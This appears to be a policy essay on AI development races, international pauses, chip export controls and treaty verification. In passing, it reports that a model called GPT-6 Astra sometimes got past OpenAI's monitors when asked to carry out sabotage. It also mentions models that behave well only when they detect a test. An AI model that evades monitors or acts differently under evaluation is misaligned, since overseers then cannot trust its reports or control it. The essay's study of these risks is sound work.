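Safety research produces information as well as methods. A government that learns from an evaluation how dangerous a system is may also learn how close its rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines when such knowledge makes a race safer.

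In one model, two states each choose how much performance to give up for safety, and the winner deploys the technology. The effect of knowing each other's capabilities depends mainly on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. In an indecisive race, luck matters so much that neither state gains much by sacrificing safety, and this knowledge usually helps. A state that finds it is far behind may stop sacrificing safety to win, and the leader can then be careful too.

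In a very decisive race, knowing each other's capabilities can be dangerous because the rivals may discover that they are close. Suppose the better performer always wins and losing is 90% as bad as a disaster. A leader with a capability lead of 0.45, on a scale where complete safety lowers performance by 1, accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If its lead is only 0.09, it accepts a 90% chance. In the paper's main example, publicly known capabilities become more dangerous than private ones once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

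Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was close behind in a race it had given low priority, and it sped up its own satellite programme. In the race for long-range missiles, the danger came from ignorance. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles and the US Air Force believed its country was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The cases show how both effects could work, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and other causes could explain them.

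Fudenberg and Koh are more positive about openness. In an extension of their model, each company's new systems stay hidden until it deploys them. When the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff but the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. A company that secretly raced for the whole delay would gain a lead equal to the delay times 1 − g. With a six-month delay, that lead is three months of full-speed progress if g is 0.5, and just over one month if g is 0.8. Faster safety progress therefore reduces the gain from cheating. Placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

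The two papers disagree largely because Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose its safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can change only how hard the state competes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can answer a rival's acceleration with their own, so openness makes promises more credible. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information might work differently in a longer game with agreements. Their result is more worrying for rivals who cannot respond to each other or who think the race is nearly over.

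They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own care, because the other's carelessness might still cause a disaster. If neither state knows either side's capability and the loser accounts for half the danger, their formula implies that both invest only about 55% as much in safety as they would if only the winner's system were dangerous. This again assumes that losing is 90% as bad as a disaster. A method that made the loser's system safe would remove this disincentive, even if it didn't make the winner's any safer.

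### Which research slows a race?

Whether safety progress slows or speeds up a race depends on what it changes. Stronger containment, emergency shutdown and monitoring make racing safer by reducing the damage when a developer goes past the level of capability it knows how to align. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, these measures favour racing because they lower the hazard above that level. They are most valuable when rivals are already racing and most likely to backfire when rivals are holding back.

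Other safety research reduces the growth that careful developers give up by pacing themselves. Automated alignment research would do this if it kept working as models improved, because the threshold would rise faster. A single breakthrough has a smaller effect because it raises the threshold only once. Both companies race safely until they reach the new threshold, and then they face the same choice as before. If the breakthrough is worth one year of full-speed development and g is 0.5, they can race safely for two years. To change the choice itself, researchers would have to keep making progress at a higher rate.

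Safety research can also make pacing more attractive by making its results more useful. In the reworked table, the shared order is worth 0.6. If safe AI could deliver more medicine and economic growth during a joint pause, raising that value to 0.74 or more, pausing would again be the better reply to a rival that paused.

A third kind of research reveals danger. It can correct a government's mistaken belief that racing is safe, though it doesn't directly make any system safer. In the reworked table, a country that learned its project's risk was above 43%, not 30%, would again prefer a joint pause to racing alone. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about countries that come to see losing control as worse than they had thought. Examples of this research include the tests showing that Astra can evade its monitors and the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

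Reliable tests will sometimes show that a system is safer than people feared. Rivals may then race harder, but they will at least have an accurate idea of the risk. False reassurance is much worse. If both governments in the table believed that research had cut the risks to 30% and 40%, when they were still 50% and 60%, they would abandon a pause with a 10% risk for a race with a 55% risk. Inflated safety scores, and models that behave well only when they detect a test, are therefore a cause of racing as well as a technical problem.

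One project often has several of these effects. A better monitoring tool can limit the harm from a misbehaving model, help researchers align the next one and expose a problem that nobody knew about. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger at every later level of capability. This captures the lasting benefit but doesn't separate the effects. Developers also choose how to use what they learn. They can use the reduction in risk to justify a more powerful release, or keep their plans unchanged and face less danger.

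The models show that risk compensation could outweigh the direct benefit of safety research, but they rely on assumed values for the danger and the prize, so they don't show that it usually does. Robert Trager co-wrote the papers on risky technologies, the safety tax and information about rivals, so their agreement is less independent than it may seem. The stronger objection to stopping safety research is that rivals may race anyway, facing the original danger with fewer ways to reduce it and without the tests that might have persuaded them to stop.

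### Should a country share safety research with its rival?

In the table, a country that discovers a safety method can't stop its rival from racing by keeping the method secret. Suppose the method reduces the risk of the country's own project to 30%, while the risk of the rival's project remains at 60%. The country now wants to race whether or not it shares the method, since racing alone gives it 0.70 and a joint pause gives it 0.57. A rival that expects this will race too, because racing gives it 0.27 and pausing gives it 0.14. The average risk is then 45%. If the country shares the method, the rival's risk falls to 40% and the average to 35%.

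Sharing even raises the country's own payoff slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, because a disaster in the rival's project would harm the country too. But if the shared method also raised the rival's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 53%, the country would be better off keeping it secret, although sharing would still make the world safer. Governments therefore have most reason to hesitate over sharing methods that improve both safety and capability.

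The answer is different if the country is firmly committed to a pause, by law or by an agreement. Without the method, its rival would get 0.40 from racing alone and 0.57 from joining the pause, so it would prefer to join. With the method, the rival would get 0.60 from racing alone. Sharing a technique that mainly makes racing safer could therefore end a pause that would otherwise have held. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, however, verified safety research by both sides can prolong an agreement.

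The size of the gap between rivals matters too. Jensen and colleagues find that when the safety tax is high, subsidies that bring competitors closer together encourage them to cut corners. When the tax is low, competitors can become evenly matched and remain careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a case in which narrowing the gap could make the race safer. A hostile laggard that is far behind but still has some chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could compete using a version it understood better. But sharing knowledge with a laggard too weak to compete could add a contestant to the race.

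A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follows the same logic by offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo weapons. The pact can hold without outside enforcement as long as both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A laggard just behind the leader has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, so a country seven months behind may not agree to such a pact.

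Research that reveals danger is more likely to slow a rival than research that makes the rival's project safer. A rival may distrust a warning from a competitor that would benefit from the delay, but if it has the test behind the warning, it can check the claim on its own models.

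## Does seeking a ceiling bring rivals together or make them hurry?

A government that wants its rival to slow down can offer to slow down too. In the earlier stag hunt, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 84% likely to do the same. If it puts the chance at 50%, it expects a payoff of 0.31 from pausing and about 0.40 from racing, so it races. A credible offer that raised the chance to 90% would raise the expected payoffs to 0.49 for pausing and 0.48 for racing, so pausing would be slightly better even though the technology had not changed.

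If the limit starts only once both sides have accepted it, and each would notice at once if the other cheated, neither has to risk stopping first. They then choose between a joint pause worth 0.54 and a joint race worth 0.29.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also has to penalize cheating enough to outweigh the gain from it. In the example, after safety research had made racing less frightening, racing alone was worth 0.70 and a joint pause 0.57, so a cheat would gain 0.13. The penalty would have to be more than 0.13 if cheats were always caught, and more than 0.26 if inspectors caught only half of them.

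AI companies have a similar problem. By July 2026 their leaders were coming to believe that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development.

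### Three labs and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three competing labs to estimate how much of their speed comes from competition and how much of it a common rule would remove. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab decides how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. One lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

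Going slowly can reduce the danger because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by enough. The month costs the lab 0.25% of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. That makes 2.75%. However, a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay across the industry has to be worth three times as much, or 8.25%, before any single lab will accept it. In general, the hurdle is

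N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Here that is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes and the whole reduction in hazard counts in favor of slowing down. The hurdle is then only the discount rate of 0.25%, which is 33 times lower than without the rule, so the labs go much more slowly.

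| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe falls just 27% as much as it would if every lab did. The lab's rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Most of the reduction comes from the lab's own absence from the race, since by the model's formula the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react. If the prize were smaller, modest restraint by one lab could even make its rivals speed up.

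Requiring more safety research reduces risk less than a common speed limit does. If every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety research, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising capability research to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for customers. Adding a common speed limit lowers the risk to 4.1%. With the speed limit and only 5% of compute going to safety, the risk would be 5.8%, so the limit accounts for nearly all of the difference.

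Risk compensation occurs here too, but it only partly offsets the benefit of safety research. If the research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. Gan finds that faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain from more productive research. In this model, the White House Accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety controls but sets no limit on speed, could therefore lower the risk but would not slow the race.

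Open publication, like a common rule, can remove the reward for moving fast. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would push the whole industry, including its own systems, into danger. In the model, the labs then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Plan A's requirement for open research relies on a similar effect. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

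### What the result depends on

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Nobody has measured how much a head start improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership. Gan chooses a value that makes racing labs in the model spend half their compute on research. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and calculates how strong the incentive to win must be to explain it.

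Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous will expect a common rule to help less. If a race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, the labs' impatience and disregard for the harm they do one another would push them past the assumed speed even without a prize. In surveys, AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the questions weren't about a takeoff at full speed.

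The length of the takeoff matters less, provided it isn't very short. If the takeoff lasts 36 months when labs race, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and cuts the risk to 4%. If it lasts less than about 13 months when they race, no strength of prize reproduces the assumed research share, and labs facing a prize of the original strength put all the compute they can into capability research.

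The most important assumption is that safety research makes good use of the extra time. Without any safety learning, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. The baseline optimistically assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that researchers learn as much from a month of work on weak models as from a month on strong ones. If researchers need strong models to study, as people who put safety research first often argue, a near standstill at the start of the takeoff is worth much less than the table suggests.

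The model also leaves out the labs' income from customers in the meantime, which would make it costly to divert all that compute to research. It leaves out foreign competitors too. A rule for American labs would remove the prize for getting ahead of one another, but they could still win or lose against Chinese labs. Internationally, the rule would be like one lab holding back on its own. The AI Futures Project still thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although in Plan A the international deal comes first.

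### How the offer could backfire

If a freeze lets each side keep whatever it has on the starting date, both sides have a reason to hurry before then. Suppose two rival countries each have 100 points of capability and are gaining 15 points a year, and a freeze will start in a year. If one diverts compute from its customers to research, it might reach 120 while the other reaches 115, and it would keep that five-point lead for as long as the freeze lasted. If both did this, neither would gain a lead, and both would have more dangerous systems during the freeze than if neither had hurried.

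MIRI's draft treaty has this weakness because it lets countries keep their existing models and chips. A country would gain by finishing a large model, or stockpiling chips, just before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could reduce the incentive by basing the limit on a past date and requiring countries to shut down any larger model finished after that date.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the harm a rush could do. If all three labs cut off their customers and put 95% of their compute into capability research, the takeoff would shorten from 18 months to 14.6, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. A common rule would lower that chance to 6%, so negotiations that provoked such a rush would still reduce the expected risk if they had more than about a 9% chance of success. If the rule could add only 12 months, they would need a 19% chance. These thresholds depend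 on a successful deal arriving before the rush has done any damage, and they would be higher if the labs weren't already racing.

A laggard may fear that a limit will keep it behind. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies led, and whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Whether a limit would preserve the American lead depends on the kind of limit. If capability scores rise 15 points a year, a seven-month lag is about nine points. A rule that stops everyone where they are would hold the United States at 100 and China at 91. A common ceiling at 100 would let China catch up, although *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that this would take longer than the seven-month lag suggests, because there is less to learn from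 a leader as the gap closes.

Under a common ceiling, the United States gives up its lead in models but keeps its much larger stock of chips, so it could run many more copies of an equally good model. China might still consider this unfair, but Washington would be less likely to accept a ceiling that also evened out chip stocks.

China may also suspect that a limit is really meant to hold it back. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the American government to keep strict controls on chip exports to China, and its head now wants the industry to slow down as much as democracies safely can. A Chinese official could reasonably see these as one policy. An offer to let China inspect American laboratories would be more convincing, because a country that only wanted to hamper its rival would be unlikely to make it.

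Another objection is that slowing down prolongs the most dangerous period. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments on both sides. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Inspections would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, so her argument is a good reason to combine them with a ceiling. It gives little support to racing, since racing countries tend to keep secrets.

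### Four ways to restrain a rival

A voluntary treaty changes what each side expects of the other and attaches penalties to cheating. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think giving up advanced AI is a nonstarter. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. Defenders of a ceiling can reply that it affects only the most capable systems and that people can keep using today's. That is a good answer for a short limit, but the loss grows each year the limit lasts.

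Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, raise a different problem, which is that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware. That could help prevent a war, but it wouldn't stop a civilian system from escaping control. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply to sceptics that a deal needs no futuristic technology, because the two countries could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This answers the technical doubts better than the political ones, since it requires the access that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to resist.

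A country could instead build up a lead and use it to bargain. In a 2024 essay quoted in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as a threat and offer to share the benefits of AI, so that its worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the same year that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do more safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

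The stag hunt can be used to estimate roughly how large a lead this requires. Suppose the coalition offers its rival a joint pause, with a 10% risk of extinction, followed by an order that the coalition leads. The rival values that order at only 0.2, so the offer is worth 0.18 to it. It refuses, because racing with even odds of winning is worth 0.29. It would accept only if the coalition were at least 76% likely to win the race. Better terms can make up for a smaller lead. If the rival valued the resulting order at 0.33, it would prefer the deal to a race with even odds.

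The main objection is that the rival may attack before it is outmatched. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in aligning superintelligence. The lead may also be too short. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty, the speaker says racing ahead of China would give safety researchers only a couple of months.

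One reply is that the leader can reassure its rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could reduce the danger of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. But this would also weaken the threat on which the entente depends, because a rival that believes the leader will never use its military superiority has less reason to accept the leader's terms.

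Deterrence by sabotage needs less trust than either of these. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country knows that its rivals would sabotage an attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. The threat alone might keep development slow. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is similar but requires an agreement.

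Deterrence works only under particular conditions, which Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out. Countries must be able to see one another's projects and damage them. Security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to get in. Training that takes many thousands of advanced chips is fairly easy to detect and sabotage, but better algorithms or security could change that. A country that protected its models well would weaken deterrence.

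The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyber attacks would be enough to stop a programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over seemingly harmless research. But they add that a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat would then become credible only very late, when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Supporters can answer that sabotage doesn't have to mean bombing and that a small delay may be enough. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees a drawback in covert attacks too, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

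James Fearon argues in the same volume that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence. If governments believed him, they would have less reason to race, to attack a country that is ahead, or to fear a ceiling. But as Mueller notes, stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

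Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory through which the United States and China would share the most advanced AI. They argue that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a laggard can catch up instantly if the leader shares its model. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could keep a better model secret. They therefore propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to make the best AI laboratory in the world. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally.

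The plan still leaves a problem of trust, because either country could run a secret project and give it a head start by putting the joint laboratory's ideas into its own models. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory's better researchers and larger computers to keep it ahead of any such project. That is plausible if both governments give the laboratory most of their chips, which inspectors would have to check. The United States would also lose much of its present advantage in compute under the equal split.

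If the laboratory did stay ahead, neither country could win by going faster, and both would bear the full danger of the shared project. Complete openness has the same effect on companies in Gan's model. The two countries could then set a ceiling for one organisation instead of negotiating one between competitors. But the proposal doesn't include a ceiling, and a laboratory that has to stay ahead of every other one may find it hard to stop.

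### How MIRI ranks the paths

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare four scenarios, none of which is the joint laboratory. In the one they favour, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use it for a worldwide halt. In a US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it globally, a scenario they base partly on Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's writing. Light-Touch continues today's mostly private development. Threat of Sabotage is the situation Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

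| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Misuse means people such as terrorists using AI to cause a catastrophe, and lock-in means a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship. The halt is rated at least as well as every other scenario in each column. A reader who accepts the ratings would therefore have no reason to prefer another scenario, even if they cared only about war.

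The ratings are judgements, and some are easy to dispute. The sabotage scenario is rated "high" for risk of war and the halt "low", yet MIRI's later treaty, which Scher co-wrote, also threatens attacks on data centres. An agreement with clear warnings should make an attack less likely, but enforcing it against a great power would be about as dangerous as sabotage without an agreement.

The table also leaves out how likely each scenario is. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, but its low risk ratings apply to a halt that is already in place and working. A failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other scenarios, possibly after a rush. They also list slower benefits as a drawback, but the ratings cover only risks.

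Their case for building the off switch is stronger than their case for using it. Someone who doubts that AI will escape control might still want governments to be able to stop a dangerous project, such as one that could give terrorists a weapon. The same registers and inspections would be useful to a joint laboratory, and a country that used its lead to negotiate an agreement would need them to check that the agreement was kept. They also create a risk, because a government that can see every large training run can misuse that power.

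### Do chip controls help or hurt?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls could make China more willing to accept a ceiling, because it would have something to gain from a deal and less chance of winning a race. They could also convince China that any limit is part of an effort to hold it back.

Paul Triolo makes the second argument in The Cairo Review, writing that the controls block progress towards an international safety regime, which can't work without China. American blacklists include several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. By May 2025 China had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths in retaliation. Triolo also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against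 the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

He adds that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chip industry, and that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now basically accepts this. If so, the controls could make a future ceiling harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips most easily when they all come from a few factories, and a separate Chinese supply chain would be harder for outsiders to watch.

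The evidence that the controls give the United States bargaining power is mostly about their effect on Chinese companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. The more recent reports that China's lag could grow to nine months also suggest that the controls are working. But *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* cites DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as proof that Chinese companies stayed close behind despite the restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, some supporters of the controls admit that a clear American advantage could take a decade.

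In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard becomes less willing to pause as it falls further behind, so even if the controls do slow China, they may not make it more willing to agree. Some of Triolo's own examples also count against the strongest version of his argument. In Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began, China presented a new network of AI safety organisations. Chinese researchers and academics attended a meeting on safety research in Singapore that year, although no leading Chinese AI company did.

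American policy has since provided something closer to a test. Rendall and colleagues report that the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing. Each change should have made China more open to limits if the controls were the main obstacle to an agreement, and less open if they were the main source of American leverage. Neither Rendall and colleagues nor Triolo compare China's position before and after the changes.

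The effect probably depends on whether China can do anything to get the controls lifted. A restriction that stays in place whatever China does makes both racing and pausing less attractive, so it gives China no particular reason to pause. Promising to sell chips to a country that accepts inspections makes pausing more attractive, and inspectors would also learn where the chips are. Triolo suggests a modest first step, relaxing controls on chips for running models as part of talks between the two governments. This would concede little on training, but it would still matter militarily because a country with more of these chips can run more copies of its models.

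## Can each side check the other's restraint, and for how long?

An agreement to limit AI will hold only if each side expects to notice cheating while it can still respond. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight proposed schemes and found that most of the attention goes to known chips, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

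### Watching known chips

Part of the checking is ordinary inspection, in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with a register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds power accounting, which compares the electricity a site should need for its declared chips with what it actually draws. A site that declares 10,000 H100 chips should need about 10 megawatts. If it draws 12, it may hold another 2,000 chips. An owner could hide the extra chips by running the declared ones below full power, so inspectors would still need to enter the building.

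It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a few chips can run the finished model. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips, which would let people use existing models but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results. Other proposals would build the monitoring into the chip, and the chip might stop working without a valid licence.

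Most methods for checking how chips are used still need development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says they must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations to withstand an attack by a state. Until then, the two sides could switch off any chips they couldn't monitor and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable, but the owners would lose all their income from those chips.

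Location tracking is closer to routine use. The Chip Security Act, an American anti-smuggling bill, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

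The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company has since said it will make some cloud providers outside the United States use its tracking technology. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. A treaty would need more than this, because tracking shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. Chinese-made chips would also need a tracking system that both governments trusted.

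### Finding hidden chips

Public records give a rough idea of how many chips outsiders can find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. A government could find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites and had no spies or search warrants. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

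Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, largely by their cooling equipment, but they may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could hold 9,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, those chips would reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours. The treaty would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites satellites can reliably find.

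New chips are easier to track, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need and TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so the search for hidden chips matters most when an agreement begins. A country that planned to cheat would do best to hide chips before it signed, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile them.

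### Checking a ban on research

A limit on chips loses its effect if researchers keep finding ways to need fewer of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on such research. He ranks them informally by cost and benefit but gives no confidence level for any, and he is uncertain how easy it would be to verify the ban overall.

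The main difficulty is that research can require very few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would start at 16. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want more computing power. If it rented a large monitored cluster, inspectors could review its training code for undeclared methods. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks. It would not catch a team with its own large hidden data centre, which he calls the hardest problem.

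To find secret projects, he would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors might interview researchers or search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

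Companies that admit to doing related work would be easier to monitor. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would keep the company's trade secrets private. But the system would have to resist tricks and report honestly. GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage, so neither government could assume that it would.

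Today, perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a government could keep track of most of them. Once AI systems can do this research, a secret project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems running on chips they have found.

Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work soon, while many checks on chips need years of engineering or at least a serious research effort. Scher also warns that some of these methods would be useful for political repression. That risk is low for protecting informants and high for software that monitors researchers' computers.

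### How quickly could a small project catch up?

Suppose a leading developer pauses and a secret project has 10% of its compute. To match the leader's existing models, the project needs methods that are ten times as efficient. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the 2024 estimate that Carlsmith uses, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 halvings and the project would catch up in

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

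Epoch AI has since estimated that the required compute falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the project would need only

12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 15 months

Other estimates vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites estimates from twofold to sixfold a year, and Barnett cites figures from threefold to 60-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Project with 10% of the leader's compute | Project with 1% |
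|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Even the method of measurement is in dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models of similar ability as a check, but describes this method as quite unreliable. The results range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold.

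The averages may also be wrong for a small project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that most of the progress came from a few major improvements, which help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold over a decade, which means the compute needed halved roughly every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain may have been only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Any serious project would attempt a far larger run than that, but the finding suggests that a project with few chips would gain less than the table implies.

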